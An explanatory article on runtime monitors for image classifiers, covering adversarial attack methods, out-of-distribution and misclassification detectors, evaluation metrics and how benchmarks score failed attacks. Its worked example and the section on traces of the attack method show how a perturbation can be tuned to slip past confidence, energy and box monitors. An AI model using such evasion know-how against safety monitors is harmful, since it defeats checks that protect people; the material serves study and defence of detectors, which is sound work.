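# Runtime detection of adversarial and other threatening inputs to image classifiers, and how detectors are benchmarked

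## What is a runtime monitor, and what makes an input threatening?

A runtime monitor is a component that checks an image classifier while it is in use, and accepts or rejects each input or prediction. Engineers want monitors because image classifiers are now used in machines whose mistakes can hurt people, such as self-driving cars, surgical robots and drones, and because nobody can test a classifier in advance on every image it will meet. Two research communities work on the problem. Dependability engineers, who study how systems can keep working correctly despite faults, want a monitor to guard against anything that might go wrong, such as an unfamiliar object, fog or a broken camera. Computer security researchers care mainly about images that somebody has altered on purpose, and they usually call the monitor a detector.

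### From pixels to a confidence score

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. The image is usually represented as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, as in Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). A grey image of h by w pixels has hw brightness values, and a colour image has three times as many, for red, green and blue. CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten everyday classes used in much of this research, has colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so each one is a list of 3,072 numbers.

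A neural network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a matrix of weights, adds constants and, in most networks, sets every negative result to zero (an operation with the name ReLU). The numbers that come out of the middle layers are the network's internal features. The last layer produces one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits z₁ to zₖ into positive numbers that add up to one:

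pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

The classifier returns the class with the largest pᵢ, and that value is its confidence. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the same logits by ten raises the confidence to 0.99995.

The confidence is not a reliable estimate of the chance that the answer is right, for two reasons. First, the list of classes has no entry for "none of these". *Outside the Box* (2019), which proposes a monitor for unfamiliar objects, starts from the example of a cat-or-dog classifier that has to answer cat or dog when it receives a picture of a frog. Second, softmax only rescales the logits, and large logits can arise for poor reasons.

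Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a version of the second problem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region the logits are a linear function of the input. When almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor, it eventually stays in a single region. There the gap between the top logit and the rest keeps growing in proportion to the factor, so the confidence in one class tends to 1, even though the input no longer resembles anything in the training data. The theorem needs only a very weak condition on the weights, but it also needs inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values stop at 1, so, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem does not apply directly to images.

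Newer classifiers are less overconfident than older ones. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that older networks go from overconfident to extremely overconfident as conditions drift away from the training data, whereas current-generation models tend to be underconfident on familiar data and shift only slightly towards overconfidence. Their confidence scores are therefore more informative, but a monitor is still needed because even a classifier whose confidence perfectly matches its accuracy is wrong one time in ten when it reports 90%.

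### What a monitor does

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a monitor as a function m that returns 0 to accept and 1 to reject. If f(x) is the classifier's label for image x and Ω(x) is the true label, a perfect monitor returns 0 whenever f(x) = Ω(x) and 1 otherwise. Nobody can build one, since a component that always had the true label would make the classifier unnecessary. Real monitors instead compute a score for each image or prediction as an indirect sign of error, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

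For other parts of a machine, engineers can often write the monitor as a simple rule. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mobile robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser. Such rules seldom work for image classification, because there is usually no second instrument that can check the classifier's answer. A laser, for example, cannot tell which speed limit a traffic sign shows. Most monitors for classifiers therefore learn from data, commonly the same data that trained the classifier, and they make mistakes of their own.

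When a monitor rejects an input, the simplest response is to discard the classifier's label. Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) used this rule in their tests for *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, accepting a label only if the monitor raised no alarm. But a self-driving car still has to act after discarding its only reading of the road. In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues list switching to a simpler controller, falling back on a spare sensor, handing control to a human driver and braking hard. They also warn that a handover is dangerous when the situation demands a fast reaction, and that an emergency stop may be the wrong move on a motorway. In medicine there is more time, and Hein and colleagues suggest that a doctor could check the diagnosis. Most research on monitors does not address what should happen after an alarm.

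False alarms do harm too, because they reduce the machine's ability to work, which dependability engineers call availability. Every monitor trades some availability for safety. In the extreme case, a monitor that rejects every image lets no error through but leaves the machine unable to work.

### Five kinds of threat

A threat is a change in the inputs met in use that can make the classifier fail. The 2021 benchmark by Ferreira and colleagues sorts threats into five kinds:

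- New classes. A dog runs across the road in front of a driving system whose list of categories contains no dogs.
- Distributional shift. The classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as when snow or fog covers a scene that the training images showed in sunshine.
- Noise. A small sensor fault or some interference speckles the image, and a person could still say what it shows.
- Anomalies. The sensor fails badly and delivers a black frame, or one with its pixels out of place, so that there is nothing left to classify.
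- Adversarial inputs. Somebody adds a faint pattern to a photograph of a whale and the classifier answers "turtle".

Researchers categorize threatening inputs differently. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, and Guérin and colleagues use three groups: novelty, covariate shift (which includes weather, lighting and sensor faults) and adversarial attacks. The survey has a separate category for semantic shift, where a known object appears in an unusual form, such as a truck lying on its side.

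*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts threatening inputs by where they lie relative to the system's specification and its training data. Its example is a camera system that finds the runway as an aircraft lands, with a written specification that calls for clear daylight. The first group contains images that violate the specification, such as those taken in fog. The second contains images that meet the specification but differ from the training images. The third contains images that resemble the training data but still produce an error, and it includes adversarial attacks. The 2021 benchmark, by contrast, counts adversarial inputs as unlike the training data. If attacked images do resemble the training data, a monitor that looks only for unfamiliar images can't be relied on to reject them.

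A classifier can also label a threatening input correctly. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and one network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. The network still classified most images correctly after the first step, and it had misclassified about 6% before any brightening. Images from new classes are the exception, because none of the available labels can be correct. A later section covers the dispute over whether a monitor should reject an odd-looking image that the classifier gets right.

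### Adversarial examples and how to make them

An adversarial example is an input that someone found by searching for a way to make a particular classifier fail, whereas fog, noise and stray dogs occur regardless of which classifier is in use. A small change found by such a search can do much more damage than a chance change of the same size.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explain the effect with a single linear unit, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε. If the attacker raises every value with a positive weight by ε and lowers every value with a negative weight by ε, the sum shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if all the weights are equally large, they typically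 shift the sum by only about εm√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072, the attacker's changes therefore shift the sum about 55 times as far as typical random changes.

Their experiments on handwritten digits support this. An attack fooled an ordinary network on 89.4% of images, and it fooled networks trained on randomly perturbed digits on 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. Training with random noise gave almost no protection, so good results on noisy images are poor evidence of how a network will handle attacks.

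Formally, if a classifier C correctly labels a natural image x as y, then another image x′ is an adversarial example if C(x′) ≠ y and the distance between x and x′ is at most ε, the perturbation budget. This definition is close to the one in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017). In a targeted attack, the attacker also chooses a wrong label t in advance and needs C(x′) = t.

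Two distances dominate the literature:

L∞(x, x′) = the largest of the differences |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

L2(x, x′) = √( Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )

An L∞ budget limits how far any single value may move, but not how many values move. An L2 budget limits the total change, measured as ordinary straight-line distance. An L∞ budget of 8/255 allows each value in a CIFAR-10 image to shift by up to 8 of the 256 brightness levels in a standard image file. If all 3,072 values shift that far, the L2 distance is 1.74. Turning one pixel from black to white gives almost the same L2 distance, 1.73, but an L∞ distance of 1, the largest possible. So a budget means little without its distance measure. According to Carlini and Wagner, no such distance measures human perception perfectly. Some attacks also fall outside these budgets, such as black lines painted on a road to imitate a lane marking.

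Once a budget limits the change δ, an attack becomes an optimisation problem. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) states it as finding the permitted δ that maximises the loss L(x + δ, y), the number that training tries to minimise. The standard attacks use the gradient of the loss or of the logits, which gives the effect of each pixel value on the result. Computing this gradient requires access to the network's weights. Four attacks recur throughout the research on detectors.

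The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

A budget of 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, was enough to change a large network's label for one photograph. With a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, the method produced the 89.4% error rate above, and the network's average confidence in those wrong answers was 97.6%.

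Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, moves the image back within the budget if the step exceeded it. Mądry and colleagues run it repeatedly from random points near the original image, so that the result does not depend on a single starting point.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) looks for the smallest L2 change to an image that alters its label. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest boundary between classes, and repeats until the label flips. Its changes were on average about a fifth the size of FGSM's, and about a tenth on ImageNet, a dataset of large photographs in 1,000 classes.

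The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) minimises the squared L2 distance plus a constant c times a penalty:

penalty = max( largest other logit − logit of the target class, −κ )

The penalty stops falling once the target class's score exceeds every other class's score by κ, so raising κ makes the classifier more confident in its errors. A search over values of c sets the penalty's weight relative to the distance.

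Because of these differences, a monitor's detection rate depends on the attack used to test it. DeepFool stops just past a decision boundary, where the two leading classes are nearly tied, so a monitor that rejects low-confidence answers should catch many of its adversarial inputs. The same monitor would accept the confident errors that FGSM produced on digits. All four attacks, as described here, target only the classifier. An adaptive attack also tries to evade the detector, so it is a harder test.

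### Counting hits and false alarms

A monitor that accepts or rejects can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways, and a table of the four counts is its confusion matrix. In the convention that Dang and colleagues use, "positive" means unsafe, so a true positive is a bad input that the monitor rejects. Some papers reverse this. Here are invented counts for 1,000 images:

| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
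|---|---|---|
| 100 images it should reject | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| 900 images it should accept | 90 false positives (FP) | 810 true negatives (TN) |

Recall is the share of bad images that the monitor rejects, 80/100 or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of good images that it rejects, 90/900 or 0.10. Precision is the share of rejections that were justified, 80/170 or 0.47, so more than half of the rejections in this example are wrong. Accuracy is 0.89, which is misleading because a monitor that accepted every image would score 0.90.

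The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts and avoids that trap:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √( (TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN) )

It runs from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (always right). The example gives 0.56, and the monitor that accepts everything gets 0 by convention.

Precision and the MCC depend on how common bad images are. If recall stays at 0.80 and the false positive rate at 0.10, but only 10 of the 1,000 images are bad, the monitor catches 8 of them and raises 99 false alarms. Precision drops to 0.07 and the MCC to 0.23. Benchmarks often contain a far higher proportion of bad images than a camera would encounter in use, so their precision figures can overstate how precise a monitor would be in practice.

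All of these numbers are calculated at a fixed threshold, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is not. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies, and the area under it equals the probability that a random bad image gets a higher alarm score than a random good one. Suppose two bad images score 0.9 and 0.4 and three good ones score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The bad image has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. Dang and colleagues caution that a high AUROC suggests a good threshold exists but doesn't ensure that it is easy to find. This matters because a monitor in a real machine has to run with one particular threshold.

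## How do monitors decide which inputs to reject?

Ferreira and colleagues sort monitors by whether they observe the classifier's input, the values in its middle layers or its output. Most of the scores described below are high for familiar images, so the monitor rejects an image when its score falls below the threshold. Reversing the sign of such a score turns it into an alarm score. Each method assumes that familiar images differ from others in a particular way, and it fails on images that break this assumption.

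### Reconstructing the input

A monitor can examine the image itself instead of the classifier's calculations. In *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection*, Sabokrou, Khalooei and colleagues (2018) trained two networks together on images of the familiar kind. The reconstructor, R, compresses an image and rebuilds it. The discriminator, D, learns to tell original images from rebuilt ones. R learns to produce images that D mistakes for originals, while keeping the squared difference between the original and rebuilt images small. After training on images of the handwritten digit 1, R badly distorted 6s and 7s.

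Sabokrou and colleagues accept an image if D(R(x)), the discriminator's score for the rebuilt image, is above a threshold. In their 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues call the method ALOOC and use the reconstruction error instead. They train one model per class and reject an image when

‖x − R(x)‖² > τ

where τ is the average error for that class during training. This is a strict threshold. If the errors are spread evenly around their average, half of the training images exceed it.

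The reconstruction error and the discriminator's score can also disagree about the same image. Sabokrou and colleagues add random noise to the training images so that R learns to remove it. When R cleans a noisy photograph, the removed noise adds to the reconstruction error, but the discriminator receives only the cleaned version.

Both scores depend on R rebuilding familiar images well and all others badly. That is plausible for new classes but less so for adversarial examples, because a faint pattern barely changes the image and may barely change the error. The method also takes up a lot of space. For 43 classes of traffic sign, Ferreira and colleagues needed almost 100 MB for the monitor and about 4 MB for the classifier.

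### Checking the internal features

Other monitors examine the layers close to the output, on the assumption that images of one class produce similar features there. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record each neuron as 1 if its value is above zero and 0 otherwise. After training the classifier, they run the training images through it again and store, for each class, the set of patterns that correctly classified images produce. They then add to each set all patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ positions. If the classifier labels a new image "car", the monitor accepts the label only if the image's pattern is in the car set.

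With 40 neurons and γ = 2, the monitor accepts 820 neighbours of each stored pattern, so the choice of γ greatly affects how often it raises an alarm. Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on handwritten digits, where the classifier got 1.19% of the validation images wrong. With γ = 0, the monitor raised an alarm on 7.66% of images, and 10.7% of those alarms were for real errors, which implies that it caught about 69% of the errors. With γ = 2, it raised an alarm on only 0.6% of images, and 31.7% of those alarms were for real errors, but it caught only about 16% of the errors.

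Cheng and colleagues emphasise that the monitor raises an alarm only when a pattern is truly absent from the stored set. Even so, the classifier correctly labelled most of the images with unseen patterns.

One bit cannot distinguish a feature value of 0.1 from one of 50. *Outside the Box* therefore records the range of each feature. For each class, it takes the smallest value l and the largest value u that each feature reaches on correctly classified training images. At runtime the monitor accepts an image with features h if

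lⱼ ≤ hⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every feature j

using the ranges of the predicted class. Geometrically, the ranges form a box. If a class falls into separate groups, such as side views and front views of cars, a single box also covers the empty space between them. The method can therefore sort each class into clusters first and draw a box around each one.

The monitor rejects an image if even one feature is out of range, so false alarms become more common as the number of features grows. Suppose a monitor tracks 512 features and a class has 5,000 training images. A new image of the same kind has about a 1 in 5,001 chance of exceeding the recorded maximum for a given feature. If the features were independent, it would exceed at least one maximum about 10% of the time. Engineers can widen the boxes to reduce false alarms, but wider boxes also let more bad images through. *Outside the Box* acknowledges that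 a point inside a box does not necessarily belong to the class.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replace the hard edges with a distance. Their score is

M(x) = max over classes c of −(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary around their class averages and how they vary together. The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance. When features are uncorrelated, it divides each feature's difference from the class average by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. The same difference therefore counts 100 times as much in a feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 as in one with a standard deviation of 1. The monitor rejects images that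 are far from every class average.

The score assumes that the features of each class form a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues point out that such features would give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. But the reverse does not follow, since softmax classifiers can work well on features with other distributions. Lee and colleagues also found that labelling images by the nearest class centre was about as accurate as softmax. This is evidence that the centres are well placed, but it is little evidence of how features are distributed far from them, which detection depends on.

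The full method also combines distances from several layers, with weights fitted on validation examples, and slightly alters each image before scoring it. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the plain distance caught 54.5% of unfamiliar images and the full method caught 96.4%, both while accepting 95% of familiar images. Dang and colleagues use only the last layer before classification and leave the images unaltered, so their results are for the plain distance.

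### Scoring the outputs

The simplest output score is the confidence itself, the maximum softmax probability:

MSP(x) = max pᵢ

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed the classifier's confidence, meaning its highest softmax probability, as a baseline score. The score works if correct answers tend to receive higher confidence than errors and unfamiliar images, even if the confidence values are unreliable. In one test, a digit classifier gave images of random noise an average confidence of 91%. The score still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90, because real digits usually scored even higher.

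Softmax discards some information, however. Adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, therefore use the logits directly. Their energy score, in its usual form, is

E(x) = −log( exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ) )

and the monitor rejects images with high energy. When one logit is well ahead of the rest, the energy is roughly that logit with a minus sign. The two scores are related by

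log MSP(x) = largest logit + E(x)

so confidence measures only how far the top logit is ahead of the others, whereas energy also reflects how high the logits are. Liu and colleagues give a real pair of images as an example. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 had a confidence of 1.0 in its label for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 in its label for a house number. The energies were −11.19 and −7.11, which are much easier to tell apart.

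Energy works if familiar images produce higher logits overall. Liu and colleagues argue that training encourages this because it raises the logit of the correct class. But training does not guarantee it, because adding 5 to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the training loss. *TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes also receive larger logits than others even when the evidence for them is no stronger. To correct for this, it subtracts each class's average logit on familiar data before computing the energy.

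Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keep the softmax but change what goes into it. Their method, ODIN, first alters the image slightly to make the classifier more confident:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log MSP(x; T))

This is the fast gradient sign method in reverse, since the attack lowers the score of the correct class. ODIN then runs the altered image through the classifier, divides the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000, and takes the maximum softmax probability:

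ODIN(x) = max over i of exp(zᵢ(x̃)/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ(x̃)/T)

At such a high temperature, the exponentials are almost linear, so the score depends mainly on the average gap between the top logit and the others. *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes ODIN's success mainly to this dependence on the logits. The method assumes that the gap is larger for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones, and that the alteration raises the scores of familiar images more. Liang and colleagues observed both effects in the networks they tested.

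ODIN needs careful tuning. High temperatures push all scores close to one divided by the number of classes. For example, logits of 9, 8 and 1 give a score of 0.3343. In their benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest score on the training data, which was 0.1007 for ten classes and 0.0237 for 43. Liang and colleagues chose T and ε using 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset they later tested on, an advantage that an engineer facing an unknown threat would not have. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) removes the need for unfamiliar images when choosing ε.

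ReAct, the last method in this group, intervenes one step before the logits. Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, noticed that unfamiliar images caused a few very large values in the last feature layer of a network trained on ImageNet. Familiar images produced much more even values. ReAct caps every feature at a limit c:

h̄ⱼ = min(hⱼ, c)

ReAct caps each feature at a threshold c, then recomputes the logits from the capped features and applies another score, usually energy. Sun and colleagues set c so that 90% of feature values on familiar data fall below it. Capping at that level reduced the classifier's accuracy from 75.1% to 73.8%, but the system can still take its label from the uncapped features. A box monitor rejects an input with an unusually large feature, whereas ReAct removes the excess so that it cannot inflate the logits. If none of an unfamiliar image's features exceed c, capping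 leaves its score unchanged.

### Detectors built for adversarial examples

Security researchers have also built detectors for attacked images. The most direct approach is to train a network on such images, and Carlini and Wagner describe two designs that do this. Grosse and colleagues attack every training image, then retrain the classifier with the results as an extra class labeled "adversarial". Gong and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network to separate clean images from attacked ones. Both designs assume that future attacks will resemble those in the training data.

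Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the two detectors for handwritten digits and trained them on examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack. Both then recognised about 98% of new images made with the same attack, but on CIFAR-10, catching 70% of attacked images with this approach meant rejecting 40% of clean ones. The attack was not designed to evade the detector in either test.

A second group of detectors applies statistical tests. Some use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images or features varies most. The detector can check whether a new image differs from the average in directions where natural images hardly vary. Lee and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance instead. They assume that an attack can change the label without moving the features into the region where the new class normally lies. They found that a detector tuned on FGSM images also recognised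 DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner images. This is better evidence than a test on a single attack, although all of these attacks targeted only the classifier, not the detector.

The third approach changes the image and checks whether the prediction changes too. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) starts from the observation that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers room to work. A squeezer removes some of the detail, for example by reducing the number of brightness levels or by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The detector compares the class probabilities before and after:

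score = max over squeezers s of Σᵢ |pᵢ(x) − pᵢ(s(x))|

and rejects the image if the score is high. The method assumes that squeezing destroys the attacker's pattern but leaves the object recognisable.

This assumption can fail because rounding can enlarge a change instead of removing it. Reducing 256 brightness levels to 16 leaves the levels 17 apart. If an attacker raises a pixel from 136 to 144, rounding returns it to 136. But if the attacker raises a pixel from 143 to 151, the rounded value rises from 136 to 153, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 17.

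*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a detection accuracy of 98.8% on handwritten digits and 87.5% on CIFAR-10. Digits are almost black and white, so they lose little when a squeezer removes brightness levels, which may explain part of the difference. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, says that results of this kind hold only if the attacker is unaware of the defence. Guérin and colleagues mention two related methods, which test whether a prediction stays the same after other image transformations or random changes to the network.

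### A worked example

An invented classifier shows how the monitors can disagree. It has three classes, and its last layer receives only two features, h₁ and h₂. The logits are 2h₁ for cat, 2h₂ for dog and always 1 for truck. On correctly classified training images, the features had these ranges:

- Cats: h₁ from 3 to 6, and h₂ from 0.5 to 4.5.
- Dogs: h₁ from 0 to 4, and h₂ from 3 to 6.

One monitor rejects inputs that the classifier labels with confidence below 0.80, another rejects inputs with energy above −6, and a third rejects inputs whose features fall outside the box for the predicted class. Each monitor receives a slightly ambiguous photograph of a cat, then the same photograph after an attack.

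| | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| Features (h₁, h₂) | (4.5, 4) | (1, 7) |
| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | 9, 8, 1 | 2, 14, 1 |
| Label | Cat (correct) | Dog (wrong) |
| Confidence | 0.73: reject | 0.99999: accept |
| Energy | −9.31: accept | −14.00: accept |
| Box | Inside the cat box: accept | h₂ is above 6: reject |

For the clean image, the confidence is e⁹ / (e⁹ + e⁸ + e¹) = 8,103 / 11,087 = 0.73, and the energy is −log(11,087) = −9.31.

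The confidence monitor rejects the clean image, though its label is correct, because the scores for cat and dog are close. It accepts the attacked image, though its label is wrong, because the attack has pushed those scores far apart. The energy monitor accepts both images and scores the attacked one as more familiar than the clean one. Only the box monitor accepts the clean image and rejects the attacked one.

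Adding ReAct with a limit of 5 would not make the energy monitor reject the attacked image. That image's second feature would fall from 7 to 5, raising its energy to −10.00, which is still well within the accepted range. The clean image would keep its score because both of its features are below 5.

### Traces of the attack method

The attack pushed h₂ further than any training image had, so the box monitor caught it. If the attacker stops earlier, at features of (1, 5.5), the logits are 2, 11 and 1, the confidence is 0.9998 and the energy is −11.00. These scores pass the confidence and energy monitors, and both features are inside the dog box, so all three monitors accept the misclassified image.

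Whether a permitted change to the photograph can produce those features depends on the network. The definition of an adversarial example allows it, since it requires only a wrong label and a change within the budget. Anything else that a set of attacked images has in common may come from the attack method. FGSM, for instance, usually changes almost every pixel value by the same amount, and a second network can learn to recognise that pattern. DeepFool produces near-ties, which an attacker can avoid by using the Carlini-Wagner attack with a higher κ. After testing ten detectors, Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties researchers had believed to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

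A monitor that catches 90% of a representative sample of foggy images should catch about 90% of similar foggy images in future. But a sample of attacked images represents only the algorithm and settings that produced it, and the next attacker can choose others. A detector can therefore have a high detection rate on such a sample and still accept many other attacked images within the same perturbation budget.

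## Should a monitor be scored on unusual inputs or on wrong predictions?

A monitor's detection rate depends on which images it is supposed to reject. In out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, it should reject images unlike the training data, while in out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection, it should reject images the classifier gets wrong. The choice can change which monitor scores best, and it matters most for attacked images, because many attacks alter an image without fooling the classifier.

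### Two definitions of a bad image

Guérin and colleagues write the two rules as sets of images. The scope of a classifier f contains every image that f labels correctly:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

where Ω(x) is the true label. A perfect OMS monitor accepts the images in D_f and rejects all others. The in-distribution set, D_ID, contains every image that comes from the same distribution as the training data, and a perfect OOD monitor accepts the images in D_ID and rejects all others.

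Only D_f depends on the classifier. Retraining the network therefore changes D_f and the ideal OMS monitor, but not the ideal OOD monitor. Both rules define how to score a monitor, not how to build one, so any method in the previous section can be scored with either.

The rules score a monitor differently on unusual images that the classifier gets right, such as an over-bright photograph of a cat that the network still labels "cat". Rejecting such an image reduces availability and prevents no error. The scores also differ on ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong, because accepting one counts as correct under the OOD rule but lets an error through. When the unusual images come from new classes, the classifier always gets them wrong, so the scores differ only on the misclassified ordinary images.

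Suppose a test set has 900 clean images and 100 attacked images, and the classifier gets 45 of the clean images and 70 of the attacked images wrong.

| Images | Number | OOD rule | OMS rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, classified correctly | 855 | Accept | Accept |
| Clean, classified wrongly | 45 | Accept | Reject |
| Attacked, classified correctly | 30 | Reject | Accept |
| Attacked, classified wrongly | 70 | Reject | Reject |

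A monitor that is perfect by one rule is mediocre by the other. A perfect OOD detector rejects exactly the 100 attacked images, so it catches 70 of the 115 errors (61%), and 30 of its 100 alarms are for correct predictions. A perfect OMS monitor rejects exactly the 115 errors. By the OOD rule, it catches 70 of the 100 attacks and raises 45 false alarms.

Another problem with the OOD rule is that nobody can say exactly where D_ID ends. For example, it is unclear whether the slightly brightened CIFAR-10 images from the first section should count as OOD. Researchers usually avoid the question by treating a dataset's own test images as in-distribution and taking the OOD images from somewhere else, but then the boundary depends on who builds the benchmark. Guérin and colleagues consider calling a set of images OOD when the classifier's accuracy on it drops below a chosen level. This definition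 is precise, but it applies to whole sets, and a monitor has to judge one image at a time.

The OMS rule uses only the true label and the classifier's prediction. Dang and colleagues give this clarity as a reason for using it in their experiments. The rule still requires some judgement, because a corruption can be so severe that the true label is in doubt. Guérin and colleagues show a photo of a dog so overexposed that they ask whether it should still count as a dog.

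### When an attack fails

The 30 attacked images that the classifier gets right in the example are failed attacks. Whether a monitor should reject such images matters in practice because some test sets contain many of them. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 89.1% accurate on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 0.8% under PGD with an L∞ budget of 8/255, but only to 43.5% under PGD with a small L1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes to pixel values, and to 46.5% under a high-confidence variant of the Carlini-Wagner attack. *MEAD* (2022), which tests detectors against several attacks at once, ran PGD with four loss functions at the same small L1 budget. These attacks fooled the classifier on 25% to 45% of images, so most of them failed.

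One view is that a detector can ignore these images. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) argues that unsuccessful adversarial examples "do not have to be detected", and proposes the undetected rate instead of the usual detection rate:

undetected rate = attacked images both misclassified and accepted / all attacked images

*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) had similarly counted an attack on a system with a detector as successful only if it changed the prediction and evaded detection. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also reports the undetected rate, together with the false positive rate on clean images.

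One argument for flagging failed attacks is that they are evidence of an attacker. An attacker who has to try many altered images before one works gives the defender many chances to notice, and a security team may want to know of any attempt. *Feature Squeezing* argues that detecting failed attacks helps to detect attacks early, whereas an alarm on a legitimate image is always undesirable. Yet it leaves failed attacks out of its AUROC, on the grounds that the correct output for them is unclear.

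Its results show how much this decision can matter. On CIFAR-10 the detector flagged 84.5% of successful attacks, 22.2% of failed ones and 4.9% of clean images. On ImageNet the figures were 85.9%, 25.0% and 8.3%. Failed attacks usually disturb the prediction less, so squeezing changes the prediction less. The figures for failed attacks are rough because fewer than 30 attacks failed on each dataset.

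Suppose a detector in the worked example flags 60 of the 70 successful attacks and 6 of the 30 failed ones. Its detection rate is 66% on all attacked images and 86% on successful ones, and its undetected rate is 10%. A paper could report any of these numbers accurately. The undetected rate is easy to misread because a weak attack lowers it. If an attack fools the classifier on only 10% of images, the undetected rate is 10% even without a detector. A paper that reports the undetected rate therefore needs to show the attack's success rate without a detector next to it.

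How to score an alarm on a failed attack depends on what the alarm does. If it discards the classifier's label, a correct answer is lost, and the alarm should count as a false alarm, as it does in OMS scoring. If it alerts a security team and leaves the label in use, the alarm is a success. A system could have both kinds of alarm, with a different threshold for each. The most useful practice for research papers is to report successful and failed attacks separately. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) does part of this by adding a separate detection rate for successful attacks on images that the classifier originally got right. Its detector caught close to 100% of them.

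### How much a good OOD score can hide

Guérin and colleagues tested whether OOD scores are a reasonable substitute for OMS scores. They started from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and a set of photographed house numbers, and combined each with nine threat sets: three collections of new classes, three changes in appearance (brightness, blur and pixelation) and three attacks (FGSM, DeepFool and PGD). With two network architectures, this made 54 scenarios.

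The first experiment simulated a perfect OOD detector by rejecting exactly the images that came from the threat sets. Even with new classes, the median recall for the classifier's errors was below 0.93, so in at least half of those scenarios the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was lower still for changes in appearance and for attacks. Precision was perfect for new classes but dropped considerably for the other threats, because the networks still classified many of the altered images correctly.

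The result for new classes follows from arithmetic. The classifier gets every new-class image wrong, and a perfect OOD detector rejects them all, so it misses only the errors on ordinary images. If a test has equally many ordinary and new-class images, and the classifier gets 8% of the ordinary ones wrong, recall is 1/1.08, or 0.93. Recall therefore depends on the classifier's accuracy and on the mix of images, and an even mix inflates it. If only 100 of 10,000 images show new classes, most errors are on ordinary images. The same classifier makes 792 errors on the other 9,900, so a perfect OOD detector catches 100 of 892 errors, or 11%.

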